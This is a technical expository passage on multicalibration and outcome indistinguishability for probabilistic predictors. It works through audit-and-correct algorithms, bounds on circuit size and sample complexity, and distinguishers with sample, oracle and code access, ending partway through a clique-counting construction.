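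Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, put both standards into a single formula. Let c(x) be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let w be a function that gives each forecast a weight. The condition is

|E[c(x) · w(p(x)) · (y − p(x))]| ≤ α

If w is always 1, this is multiaccuracy. If w can be 1 on any one bin and 0 elsewhere, it is multicalibration in bins, with the error measured as a share of the whole population. There are useful standards in between. For example, adding the weight w(p) = p to multiaccuracy is enough to detect the predictor that split identical people into zeros and ones. When the error is zero, this weight gives E[c·p·p*] = E[c·p²], and so E[c·p²] ≤ E[c·p*²] by Cauchy–Schwarz. Since the averages of p and p* agree within the group, the forecasts there cannot vary more than the true probabilities do.

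### One correction

Suppose a predictor predicts a probability of 0.5 for each of 1,000 people, and 500 of them turn out positive. The predictor is calibrated overall, but the test class contains a group of 200 people, 160 of whom are positive. The group's rate is 0.8, so the prediction for its members is 0.3 too low.

The natural correction is to raise the forecast for these 200 people to 0.8. Assume that their true probabilities also average 0.8. For a member with true probability p*, the squared distance from the truth falls by

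(0.5 − p*)² − (0.8 − p*)² = 0.6p* − 0.39

This is negative for members whose true probability is below 0.65, so their forecasts get worse. The average fall over the group is still 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.39 = 0.09, which is 0.3². The group is a fifth of the population, so the mean squared distance to p* falls by 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018. The correction requires only the group's average, not each member's probability.

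After the correction, the other 800 people still have a forecast of 0.5, but only 340 of them, or 42.5 percent, are positive. If the test class includes the whole population as a group, the predictor is no longer calibrated on it. Lowering these 800 forecasts to 0.425 reduces the mean squared distance by a further 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.0045.

### Audit, correct, repeat

The general algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues does the same thing many times:

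1. Give everyone a forecast of 0.5.
2. Look for a group and a bin where the average forecast differs from the average outcome by more than α, ignoring bins that are too small.
3. Shift the forecasts of the group's members in that bin by the difference, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no group fails, then replace every forecast by the average of its bin.

The corrections eventually stop, even though one can upset another. The proof uses the mean squared distance between p and p*, which is at most 0.25 at the start and is never below 0. As in the example, shifting the forecasts of a fraction β of the population by an error of δ lowers this distance by βδ². Clipping forecasts to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase the distance, because p* lies within that range. Each group holds at least a fraction γ of the population, and each bin at least a fraction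 αλ of its group, so β is at least αλγ. Since δ is more than α, every correction lowers the distance by at least α³λγ, and there can be at most 1/(4α³λγ) corrections.

Using samples instead of exact averages changes the limit on the number of corrections only by a constant factor. When λ = α, multicalibration needs O(1/(α⁴γ)) corrections, where O(…) means "at most a constant times". Multiaccuracy needs only O(1/(α²γ)), because each of its corrections applies to a whole group. With exact averages and α = γ = 0.1, the limits are 25,000 corrections for multicalibration and 250 for multiaccuracy.

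This argument assumes nothing about p*. The limit is the same whether nature is random, deterministic, or designed by an adversary, and it doesn't depend on the number of groups. The algorithm never has to measure the distance to p*, because the proof guarantees that every correction reduces it.

### How large the predictor has to be

The corrections also provide a recipe for a circuit that computes the forecasts. It starts from 0.5 and has one stage per correction. Each stage checks whether the case belongs to the relevant group and whether the current forecast is in the relevant bin, and if so adds the shift. If a circuit of size s can recognise each group, the whole predictor has size

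O(s/α⁴γ)

apart from the gates needed for the arithmetic.

So a predictor can pass every test in the class with a fixed multiple of the computation a single test uses, however complicated Nature is and however many tests there are. If 1,000 gates are enough to recognise each group, and α and γ are 0.1, the formula gives about 100 million gates, ignoring the constant. An arbitrary rule on 100-bit files needs roughly 10³⁰ gates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the predictor as "only slightly larger" than the groups' circuits, which understates a factor of 100,000. Halving the tolerance α multiplies that factor by 16.

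A predictor can be made multicalibrated with little loss of accuracy. Suppose a bank has an accurate predictor h, such as a neural network, that may be badly calibrated on some groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add to the test class the sets of people to whom h gives similar forecasts. Any predictor that is multicalibrated on the larger class has a mean squared distance to p* that exceeds h's by less than 6α. A constant forecast of 0.5 is never more than 0.25 from p* in mean squared distance, so this bound is trivial when α is above about 0.04. Their proof gives a more useful result: the distance to p* falls by at least the mean squared change in the forecasts minus (4α + λ), so large changes are improvements. Multicalibrated forecasts also lead to good decisions under many loss functions.

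### Where the computational difficulty lies

Checking one group takes little computation, but there may be too many groups to check one by one. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by four of them. If a group can use any number of attributes, each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored, which gives 3¹⁰⁰ groups, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The algorithm needs a faster way to find a group that fails the check.

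Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that this search is essentially *weak agnostic learning*, a known problem in learning theory. In this problem, each case has a label between −1 and 1, and each rule in C answers 1 or −1 for each case. A rule's correlation with the labels is the average of its answer times the label. If some rule in C has a correlation above ρ, a weak agnostic learner for C must return a rule with a correlation above some smaller number τ. The returned rule need not belong to C, and its answers can be any numbers between −1 and 1. The learner is "agnostic" because it can't assume that any rule in C generated the labels, and "weak" because a slight correlation is enough.

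Such a learner can perform the audit if each person in one bin is labeled with half the difference between forecast and outcome, and everyone else is labeled 0. If the forecasts in the bin are right on average but too high for some group, the rule "answer 1 for members and −1 for everyone else" correlates with the labels. The learner then returns a rule, which may not match any group in the class. Moving each forecast in the bin slightly in the direction opposite to the rule's answer still brings the predictor closer to p*. The learner may have to detect very small correlations, such as 0.00005 when α, λ and γ are all 0.1.

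The reduction also works in the other direction, so a fast way to learn multicalibrated predictors would give a fast weak agnostic learner. In the example with 1,000 people, the corrected forecasts are 0.8 for the group and 0.425 for everyone else. Guessing "positive" when the forecast is above one half and "negative" otherwise is right for 160 people in the group and 460 outside it, which gives a correlation of (620 − 380)/1,000 = 0.24. The group's membership rule has the same correlation. In general, if some rule in C has correlation ρ, such guesses have a correlation of at least ρ/4 − 4α, except when giving everyone the same answer already works well enough.

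Weak agnostic learning is believed to be hard for many classes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time of any method that works for all classes grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

In the example of borrowers whose repayment depends on a secret key, a small circuit with the key built in identifies exactly the people who will repay. If the test class contains all circuits of that size, the lender's forecast of 0.5 for everyone fails multicalibration badly. A small predictor that passes exists, but finding it would mean breaking the scrambling function. The lender is like an agent with a Dutch book against it that nobody can find. The circuit bound limits the computation needed to *use* a multicalibrated predictor, but *finding* one can take vastly more.

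Multiaccuracy behaves differently. A weak agnostic learner is enough to achieve it, but Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, show that a multiaccurate predictor may be useless for learning. A small example illustrates the problem. Group A has 200 people, of whom 150 are positive, and group B has 200, of whom 50 are positive. A predictor gives these forecasts:

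| Group | Forecast | People | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| A | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| B | 0.5 | 100 | 0 |

The average forecast is 0.75 in A and 0.25 in B, so the predictor is multiaccurate on both groups. Yet exactly half of the people with each forecast are positive, so someone who sees only the forecasts can do no better than chance. Knowing only each person's group is enough to predict 300 of the 400 outcomes correctly, a correlation of 0.5. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs for every class C that some pseudorandom function can fool. They also prove that it cannot occur when the best rule in C has a correlation r above 0.5, because predictions based on a perfectly multiaccurate predictor then achieve a correlation of at least 2r − 1.

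The predictor in the table is badly calibrated over the whole population, and fixing that is enough to solve the problem. If a predictor is multiaccurate on C and calibrated overall, guessing from its forecasts does at least as well as the best rule in C. This combination, *calibrated multiaccuracy*, takes about as much computation as multiaccuracy alone. It is weaker than multicalibration because it allows forecasts to be miscalibrated inside a group as long as the errors cancel, but it may be the better choice when computation is limited.

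### How much data it takes

A small sample can also mislead an audit. The bins depend on the current forecasts, which depend on earlier audits of the same data, so the algorithm may correct errors that appear in the sample only by chance. Collecting fresh data for every correction would avoid this but would require much more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead added noise to the audit's results using methods from *differential privacy*, which limit the influence of any one person's record. Their algorithm needs about log|C|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5) outcomes, where |C| is the number of groups. This number grows with the logarithm of |C|, so testing a million groups takes only twice as much data as testing a thousand.

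Later work mostly uses a different measure of error. For each group and forecast value, the gap between the forecast and the rate of positive outcomes is multiplied by the fraction of the whole population that is in the group and receives that forecast. A group's error is the sum of these products over all forecast values, and the overall error is the largest of any group. In the example with 1,000 people, the original forecast has an error of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The question is how many outcomes a learner needs to reduce this error to ε.

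*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about 1/ε³ outcomes are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration when the number of groups may grow as a power of 1/ε. Ordinary calibration needs only about 1/ε², because a forecaster can estimate the overall average and give it to everyone. Multicalibration for a fixed number of groups also needs only about 1/ε², because the forecaster can estimate the average in each cell formed by the groups' overlaps. Ten groups, for example, divide the population into at most 1,024 cells.

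The proof that 1/ε³ observations are necessary uses about 1/ε types of case, whose true probabilities rise in small steps, and a small set of groups chosen so that multicalibrated forecasts must be nearly right for almost all the types. Distinguishing probabilities that differ by about ε takes around 1/ε² observations of each type, so the 1/ε types together require about 1/ε³.

The methods that first reached this rate came from sequential forecasting. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, note that methods like audit-and-correct use polynomially more data than necessary. The sequential methods run a forecaster through the dataset one case at a time and average the forecasting rules it used along the way. But the averaged rules produce random forecasts, so two borrowers with identical files can get different probabilities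 by chance, which is awkward for a standard meant to ensure fairness.

In June 2026, Noarov and Roth's *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* reached the same rate without random forecasts. They explain why this was difficult with a population in which half the people are always negative and half always positive. A predictor gives each negative person a forecast of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. It gives each positive person a forecast of 2/3 with probability 2/3, and 1/3 otherwise. A third of the people with a forecast of 1/3 are then positive, as are two thirds of those with a forecast of 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. If it instead draws one forecast for each type and gives it to everyone of that type, the calibration error is at least 1/6 whatever it draws.

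Fixing the coin tosses in advance does no harm when every type is rare, because the errors mostly cancel. For very common types, the learner can estimate the rate directly. The difficult types each make up between about ε³ and ε of the population, which is too common for the errors to cancel and too rare for a good estimate. Noarov and Roth compute a confidence interval for each type, which is narrower the more often the type appears in the data, and allow random forecasts only in or near that interval. The more common a type is, the less its forecast can vary, so it is then safe to fix the coin tosses.

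The table shows how the data requirement has fallen, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Method | Outcomes needed | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Original audit-and-correct algorithm (2017) | 1/ε⁷ | Fixed |
| First methods based on sequential forecasting (2022) | 1/ε⁴ | Random |
| Best earlier method with fixed forecasts (2023) | 1/ε⁶ | Fixed |
| Improved sequential methods (2025) | 1/ε³ | Random |
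| Noarov and Roth (June 2026) | 1/ε³ | Fixed |

For an error of 0.1, the last result reduces the number of outcomes required for fixed forecasts from the order of a million to the order of a thousand. Estimates for the early algorithms differ. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*, put the requirement for several of them, including the original, at 1/ε¹⁰ or worse. The new algorithm avoids wasting data and runs in polynomial time, but it keeps running totals for every group, so searching an enormous class is still difficult.

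### What one can multicalibrate

For a yes-or-no outcome, a single probability specifies the whole distribution. For a numerical outcome, such as the length of a hospital stay, a forecaster may want to predict the mean, the median, the variance or something else. Multicalibration makes sense for only some of these.

Noarov and Roth (2023) proved in *The Statistical Scope of Multicalibration* that, under mild technical conditions, one can multicalibrate forecasts of a continuous single-number property exactly when the property is *elicitable*. A property is elicitable if some loss function has its smallest expected value when the forecast equals the property's true value. Squared error elicits the mean, absolute error elicits the median, and asymmetric versions of absolute error elicit the other quantiles.

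No loss function elicits the variance. An example in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) can be applied to hospital stays. Suppose half of the patients always stay one day and half always stay two. The variance within each type is 0, so calibration within each type requires a forecast of 0. But the variance among all patients with that forecast is 0.25, so even a forecaster who knows how long every patient will stay fails calibration on the whole population. The mean doesn't have this problem, because mixing two populations with the same mean gives a population with that mean. Noarov and Roth's proof depends on this property of mixtures.

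One can still multicalibrate the variance together with the mean. The forecasts for the two types are then "mean 1, variance 0" and "mean 2, variance 0", so the test no longer pools them. One can likewise multicalibrate conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, together with the quantile that marks where those cases begin.

Each additional property requires more data. For k linked properties and an error of ε, Lu and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds of 1/ε^(k+2) outcomes, up to logarithmic factors. At an error of 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 outcomes for the mean and variance, and 100,000 if the forecaster adds skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is.

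Outcomes with many categories require a lot of data for a similar reason. If each probability has to be a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 possible forecasts for two categories, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten, and multicalibration checks each of them separately. Gopalan and colleagues found that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of categories. If the test instead uses only a few powers of the forecast as weights, the requirement grows only polynomially, and the test still prevents forecasts from varying more within a group than the true probabilities do.

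## Outcome indistinguishability

Multicalibration compares forecasts with frequencies, one group at a time. Under outcome indistinguishability, an auditor can run any algorithm in the test class to see whether that algorithm can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the predictor.

Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits a program for estimating patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives a patient's file with an outcome attached, which is either what happened to the patient or the result of tossing a coin that lands on "survived" with the probability the program gave. The program passes if the board cannot tell which kind of outcome it received.

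Formally, draw a case x from the population. Let y be Nature's outcome for x, and let ỹ be a simulated outcome, which is 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. A distinguisher A is an algorithm that outputs 0 or 1. The predictor p is *outcome indistinguishable* with tolerance ε if every A in the test class satisfies

|Pr[A(x, y; p) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the distinguisher's advantage. Both terms use the same population of cases, so any advantage must come from a difference in the outcomes. A predictor fails if its simulated outcomes make the distinguisher output 1 too often or too rarely, so an output of 1 does not mean that the predictor has passed.

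The p after the semicolon stands for the distinguisher's access to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues define four levels:

- *No access*: the board receives only the file and the outcome.
- *Sample access*: the board also receives the program's forecast for that patient.
- *Oracle access*: the board can ask the program for a forecast for any other patient, such as one with the same file who is ten years older.
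- *Code access*: the board receives the program's full code.

Each level is at least as demanding as the one before, because a distinguisher can always reproduce the previous level's access. With sample access it can ignore the forecast it receives, with oracle access it can query only the forecast for the individual being tested, and with code access it can run the code to answer its own queries. The first two levels are equivalent to multiaccuracy and multicalibration, respectively. At the oracle and code levels, the predictor may have to be much larger than the distinguishers.

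### Turning groups into distinguishers and back

In the earlier example, the predictor gives 0.5 to each of 1,000 people, including a group S of 200 people of whom 160 are positive. The group corresponds to a distinguisher that outputs 1 if x is in S and y = 1. It outputs 1 with probability 0.16 on Nature's outcomes and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 on simulated ones. The distinguisher's advantage of 0.06 is the group's share of the population (0.2) times the error in the group's average forecast (0.3).

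The same holds for any group:

advantage = Pr[x in S] × |E[p(x) − p*(x) | x in S]|

If every group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, then a predictor that keeps all these advantages below αγ is multiaccurate with tolerance α.

For the other direction, take any deterministic distinguisher A that receives only the file and the outcome. Let S₁ be the set of cases where A outputs 1 if the outcome is 1, and S₀ the set where A outputs 1 if the outcome is 0. (A case can be in both sets.) On case x, the probability that A outputs 1 is p*(x)·A(x,1) + (1 − p*(x))·A(x,0) under Nature, and the same expression with p in place of p* under the predictor. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over cases gives

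advantage = |E[(p*(x) − p(x)) · (A(x,1) − A(x,0))]|

The A(x,1) part is the error on S₁ and the A(x,0) part is the error on S₀, each weighted by the group's share of the population. If p is multiaccurate on both groups with tolerance ε/2, the advantage is at most ε.

Suppose the board outputs 1 for patients under 70 who survived and for older patients who died. Then S₁ contains the patients under 70 and S₀ contains everyone else. The board can have a large advantage only if the average forecast is wrong for at least one age group.

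The translation hardly changes the amount of computation. Turning a group into a distinguisher takes one extra AND gate, and turning a distinguisher into a group only requires fixing its outcome input to 0 or 1.

### Adding the forecast

With sample access, the board can detect the multiaccurate predictor that forecast 1 for half of a group and 0 for the rest, although everyone's true probability was 0.5. The board checks for patients who survived despite a forecast of 0. Such patients make up a quarter of the group under Nature and never occur in the simulation, so the advantage within the group is 0.25.

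Receiving the forecasts helps a distinguisher only if it cannot compute them from the files. The predictor is usually a larger circuit than the distinguishers, so its forecasts can contain information that they could not compute.

To get multicalibration in general, we round every forecast to the centre of one of m bins. For each group S and bin centre v, we include a distinguisher that outputs 1 if x is in S, the forecast is v and y = 1. Its advantage is the fraction of the population in that group and bin, times the gap between v and the average true probability there. Keeping all these advantages small therefore calibrates the forecasts within each group. Conversely, a distinguisher that receives the forecast defines 2m groups, one for each combination of outcome and bin. Multicalibration on those groups with tolerance ε/4 keeps the distinguisher's advantage below ε.

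The tolerances are not interchangeable, though. Multicalibration applies to bins that hold as little as α/m of a group, and the group may hold only γ of the population. To keep the error in such a bin below α, the advantage must stay below α²γ/m. With α and γ at 0.1 and ten bins, that limit is 0.0001. An ε of 0.01 allows forecasts to be completely wrong for 1 percent of the population.

### How large the predictor has to be

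Dwork and colleagues construct the predictor with a loop much like the audit-and-correct algorithm for multicalibration. It starts with a forecast of 0.5 for everyone. Suppose some distinguisher A outputs 1 more often on Nature's outcomes than on simulated ones, and the difference Δ is greater than ε. The loop then adds

(Δ/2) · (A(x,1) − A(x,0))

to each forecast and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. If A outputs 1 more often on simulated outcomes, Δ is negative and the same formula applies.

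By the formula for the advantage, the average of (p* − p)·(A(x,1) − A(x,0)) is Δ, so the change moves the forecasts towards p* on the whole. Expanding the square shows that the mean squared distance to p* falls by at least Δ² − Δ²/4 = 3Δ²/4. This distance is at most 0.25 at the start, so the loop stops after at most 1/(3ε²) rounds. Each round adds two copies of a distinguisher and some arithmetic to the predictor's circuit. If the distinguishers have size at most s, the predictor has size

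O(s/ε²)

With ε = 0.1, there are at most 33 rounds. For distinguishers of 1,000 gates, the predictor then has about 66,000 gates, plus those needed for the arithmetic.

This looks much smaller than the O(s/α⁴γ) for multicalibration only because ε measures errors as a share of the whole population. Guaranteeing multicalibration with α and γ at 0.1 would require an ε of 0.0001, which would put the limit at 33 million rounds. Correcting the bins directly takes at most 25,000 rounds, because the direct method shifts a bin by its full error, whereas this loop takes steps in proportion to the advantage, which is tiny when the bin is small.

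### What passing establishes

The lender's forecast of 0.5 passes even though each borrower's outcome is already determined, so passing does not mean that p is close to p*. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) show in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that no distinguisher's advantage can exceed the average error E|p(x) − p*(x)|, and that the largest advantage equals this error if the test class contains every possible distinguisher. The bound holds because A(x,1) − A(x,0) always lies between −1 and 1.

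The best distinguisher outputs y when p*(x) is above p(x) and 1 − y otherwise. For the borrowers, it checks whether the outcome matches the scrambling function. Real outcomes always match and simulated ones match half the time, so the advantage is 0.5, which equals the lender's average error. But nobody can run this check without the secret key.

Hu and colleagues see a benefit in ignoring some errors. Suppose a self-driving car must judge whether the road is blocked, and there is too little training data to get the error rate below 1 percent. That rate is tolerable if the errors involve leaves and plastic bags, but not if they involve parked cars. Using distinguishers that test for large obstructions directs the limited data toward reducing the dangerous errors. Hu and colleagues would sometimes prefer a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest distinguishing advantage of 0.01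 to one where both are 0.1.

The choice of distinguishers also affects how much data a learner needs. Suppose a learner knows that every outcome in one half of the population is 0 and knows nothing about the other half. If the distinguishers examine only the first half, the learner needs no data. If the class contains every distinguisher that examines the second half, the learner has to find p* there.

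Whether a predictor passes also depends on what the files contain. A genome, for example, doesn't determine whether someone will repay a loan. If a bank adds transaction histories to its files, a predictor that passed before may fail against new distinguishers. The bank can then resume the loop from its current predictor. Let p* be the true probability given everything that the files will ever contain. Every round moves the predictor closer to p*, so the limit of 33 rounds at ε = 0.1 applies to the total across all extensions.

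### Comparing forecasts with the true probabilities

A stricter standard compares p with p* directly. Suppose the board receives a patient's file, the real outcome and a probability q, and must tell whether q is p*(x) or p(x). If no distinguisher in the class has an advantage above ε, the predictor is *prediction indistinguishable*. Dwork and colleagues show that this standard is too demanding, even when the distinguishers are very simple.

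One such distinguisher outputs 0 with probability |y − q|, and 1 otherwise. If Nature is deterministic, p*(x) always equals y, so the distinguisher always outputs 1 when q is p*(x). When q is p(x), it outputs 0 with probability |p*(x) − p(x)|, so its advantage is the average error of p. The lender's forecast of 0.5 fails because the distinguisher has an advantage of 0.5, this time without using the key. More generally, if the true probabilities are on average within τ of 0 or 1, any predictor that passes with tolerance ε has an average error of at most 4τ + ε.

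This distinguisher is useless if p* is 0.5 for everyone, because |y − q| then averages 0.5 whatever q is. Squaring the difference fixes this. By the identity for squared error, a distinguisher that outputs 0 with probability (y − q)² has an advantage of exactly E[(p(x) − p*(x))²], whatever p* is. Prediction indistinguishability therefore amounts to requiring that p be close to p*. Limiting the distinguishers' computing power doesn't help, because p*(x) gives them information they could not compute. Nobody could carry out the comparison anyway, because p* is never observed.

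There is an exception for distinguishers that output 1 about equally often whenever the outcomes are drawn from the probabilities they receive. Many tests in the forecasting literature are of this kind, since they are designed so that true probabilities almost always pass. Such a distinguisher outputs 1 about as often on real outcomes paired with p* as on simulated outcomes paired with p. Telling p* from p then amounts to telling real outcomes from simulated ones, and the two standards agree up to a factor of three in ε.

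### Several cases at once

A distinguisher's advantage can grow from small to large as it receives more outcomes. Suppose 51 percent of a population is positive and a predictor gives everyone 0.5. A distinguisher that receives one outcome has an advantage of at most 0.01. One that receives 10,000 outcomes, and outputs 1 if more than 5,050 are positive, has an advantage of about 0.68.

Dwork and colleagues limit this growth with a standard argument from cryptography. Suppose a distinguisher has an advantage of ε on m cases. If the m real outcomes are replaced with simulated ones one at a time, its probability of outputting 1 changes by ε in total, or ε/m per replacement on average. A one-case distinguisher can get an advantage of ε/m by running the m-case distinguisher with its own case in a random position and real and simulated outcomes in the others. So if no one-case distinguisher has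 an advantage above ε/m, no m-case distinguisher has one above ε.

To fill the other positions, the one-case distinguisher must be able to collect real cases beforehand and query the predictor, or have suitable examples built into its circuit. For 100 cases and ε = 0.1, the guarantee also requires a one-case tolerance of 0.001, which raises the limit on the number of rounds at the first two levels from 33 to about 333,000.

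### Outcomes beyond yes or no

A forecast of the mean is not enough to simulate a numerical outcome such as the length of a hospital stay. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines several versions of outcome indistinguishability for such outcomes.

In *generative* outcome indistinguishability, the model gives a full probability distribution for each patient's stay, and the distinguisher can inspect it. The *parametric* version simplifies this by assuming a family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and the model predicts the mean and variance. If the assumption is wrong, the standard may be impossible to meet. Suppose hospitals record stays in whole days. A draw from a normal distribution is almost never a whole number, so a distinguisher that checks for whole numbers has an advantage of nearly 1, whatever mean and variance the model predicts.

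The other two versions are for forecasters who predict only some statistics of each patient's outcome distribution. *Existential* outcome indistinguishability requires that a single model, matching the predicted statistics for every patient, passes all the distinguishers. *Oblivious* outcome indistinguishability considers only distinguishers whose probability of outputting 1 depends on a patient's outcome distribution only through those statistics. If stays last at most 30 days and the statistic is the mean, a distinguisher that outputs 1 with probability y/30 for a stay of y days qualifies, but one that checks for stays of exactly one day does not. The oblivious version is weaker because passing each distinguisher may require a different model.

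The oblivious version is equivalent to multicalibration for statistics that become simple averages once the mean is fixed, such as the variance, which for a fixed mean μ is the average of (y − μ)². This also shows why a forecaster can multicalibrate the variance together with the mean but not on its own. If the distinguishers ignore the predicted mean, even the existential version doesn't guarantee that the predicted variance is near the true one.

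### Pseudorandomness and regularity

More than a decade earlier, in 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan published a version of the no-access result, the *complexity-theoretic regularity lemma*. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) restates it in terms of circuits. Let g be any function, however complicated, that gives each n-bit string a probability. For every size s and tolerance ε, there is a simulator h of size O(s), with a constant that depends on ε, such that no distinguisher of size s can tell outcomes drawn from g apart from outcomes drawn from h with an advantage above ε. If g is p* and h is p, this is outcome indistinguishability with no access. The simulator also has a similar form, a scaled sum of a few distinguishers, cut off at 0 and 1.

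The lemma is named after Szemerédi's regularity lemma in graph theory, which divides the vertices of any large, dense graph into a limited number of parts so that the edges between most pairs of parts look randomly distributed. If we treat each pair of vertices as a case whose outcome is 1 when an edge joins them, the predictor forecasts the density of edges between their two parts. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that multiaccuracy corresponds to a weaker lemma by Frieze and Kannan, while Szemerédi's lemma corresponds to a standard stricter than multicalibration.

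Ordinary multicalibration measures calibration error one group at a time, so every forecast value can be badly wrong for some group, as long as it is a different small group each time. *Strict multicalibration* takes the error of the worst group at each forecast value and then averages over the values.

Their example uses a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, where each cell is a case and the first r cells of row r are positive. The predictor gives every cell its row's true rate, so it is calibrated in each row. The positive cells of each row form a group. In row 50, the group's forecast is 0.5 although all its outcomes are 1. But each group holds at most 1 percent of the population, and no group's distinguisher has an advantage above 0.0025. A single distinguisher that covers all 100 groups, by checking that the column number is at most the row number and that y = 1, has an advantage of about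 0.17.

Under standard assumptions, a pseudorandom generator can withstand tests that use far more computation than it does, whereas the outcome-indistinguishable predictors above are larger than the distinguishers they withstand. Dwork and colleagues trace this difference to a problem in cryptography called *leakage simulation*, which is equivalent to no-access outcome indistinguishability. In leakage simulation, an adversary learns some bits related to a secret, and the goal is to show that an efficient simulator could have produced convincing fakes. Researchers had already proved that a simulator for a single bit needs on the order of 1/ε² calls to the distinguishers if it uses them as black boxes and runs them only on the case in question. All known constructions for multiaccuracy and multicalibration worked this way, so none could improve on the factor of 1/ε².

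Dwork and colleagues conclude that no such predictor can be smaller than the distinguishers and still pass them all. That limit applies when the size of the distinguishers is fixed first. Dwork and Tankala show that if the size can depend on Nature, within a range set in advance, some predictors can pass distinguishers much larger than themselves. They obtain these predictors from the construction for code access.

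## Tests that may inspect the predictor

The medical board can learn more if it may ask the program about other patients. Suppose the program gives 1,000 patients a forecast of 0.5, but for 200 of them it would give an otherwise identical patient ten years older a better chance. That is odd, so the board checks those 200 and finds that only 60 survived. A distinguisher that outputs 1 for the survivors in this group has an advantage of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the group's share of the patients times the gap between its forecast and its survival rate. The program's answers are the same whether the outcome in the file is real or simulated, so the board can't learn anything about Nature from them alone. But it can use them to find groups that it could not have computed from the files.

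### Auditing the current draft

Letting distinguishers query the predictor seems to make the construction circular. The loop in the previous section builds the predictor out of distinguishers, but these distinguishers can't run until the predictor exists.

Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the distinguishers query the current draft. In each round, the loop runs every distinguisher and uses the draft to answer its queries. If no distinguisher has an advantage above ε, the draft is finished, because it is the same predictor that they queried. If some distinguisher does, the loop corrects the forecasts as before, using the outputs that the distinguisher gave with the old draft.

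A distinguisher may behave differently in the next round because it queries a new draft. The proof that the loop stops still holds, because each correction lowers the mean squared distance to p* by more than 3ε²/4, and that distance does not depend on the distinguishers. The limit therefore remains 33 rounds at ε = 0.1. Queries also don't increase the amount of data needed. With fresh data in every round, the loop needs about log N/ε⁴ outcomes for N distinguishers, or on the order of 100,000 for a million distinguishers at ε = 0.1.

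### Why the size multiplies

Queries do make the predictor larger. With sample access, a distinguisher needs only the forecast for the case in front of it. The circuit has already computed that forecast, so a few wires can carry it to the distinguisher. A query about another patient means running the draft on a different input, and that takes a separate copy of the whole draft. Each correction uses two copies of a distinguisher, one for each possible outcome, and each copy makes up to q queries. If the distinguishers have size s and the draft in round t has size sₜ, the next draft has size at most

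sₜ₊₁ ≤ 3s + (2q + 1)·sₜ

The 3s covers the two distinguishers and the arithmetic. With sample access, each round adds a fixed number of gates, but here each round multiplies the size by about 2q + 1. After O(1/ε²) rounds the predictor has size

s · q^O(1/ε²)

If each distinguisher has 1,000 gates and makes ten queries, the loop stops within three rounds at ε = 0.3, and the predictor has at most about 1.4 million gates. At ε = 0.1 the loop can take 33 rounds, and the limit rises to about 6 × 10⁴⁵ gates. This limit is useless for 100-bit files, because a table of every possible file has only about 10³⁰ entries. It is informative for 200-bit files, where the table has about 10⁶⁰ entries, although a circuit of either size would be too large to build.

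### Reading the code

A distinguisher that reads the predictor's code needs more gates when the code is longer. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the distinguishers grow in size with the predictor, and the amount of computation required depends on how fast they grow. The table ignores constant factors.

| What a distinguisher can do | Size of the predictor |
|---|---|
| Receive the forecast for the case at hand | s/ε² |
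| Spend extra gates up to about the square root of the code's length | s/ε⁴ |
| Make q queries | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Spend a number of gates polynomial in the code's length | s^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

A predictor can withstand a brief look at its code without growing much. It becomes enormous when the distinguishers can be polynomially larger than it is, because each round then raises its size to some power. If that power is 2, a draft of 1,000 gates grows to a million, then to 10¹², then to 10²⁴. After 33 rounds the number of gates would have about 26 billion digits, and a lookup table would be smaller unless the files were longer than about 86 billion bits. The result is of theoretical value because, for a fixed ε, the limit on the predictor's size is a polynomial in s, however complicated Nature is.

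### Cheap tests that force an expensive predictor

Dwork and colleagues prove, under an assumption discussed below, that no construction can avoid this growth entirely. They describe a Nature and a set of fast distinguishers with oracle access to the predictor, and show that only a slow predictor can pass these distinguishers' tests.

Their example uses *cliques*. In a network of n people, a k-clique is a group of k people who all know one another. A network of 1,000 people has about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, too many to check one by one for 10-cliques. But counting the 10-cliques becomes easy with the help of someone who can count 9-cliques. The helper counts the 9-cliques among each person's acquaintances. The sum of these 1,000 counts includes each 10-clique ten times, once for each member, so dividing it by ten gives the number of 10-cliques.

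In the Nature that Dwork and colleagues construct, each case is a network together with a clique size j, and the outcome is a yes-or-no fact about the number of j-cliques in the network. There is one distinguisher for each clique size:

1. It outputs 0 if the case has a different clique size.
2. Otherwise, it works out the number of j-cliques by querying the predictor about (j − 1)-cliques in the n smaller networks.
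3. It outputs 1 if the outcome agrees with that number.

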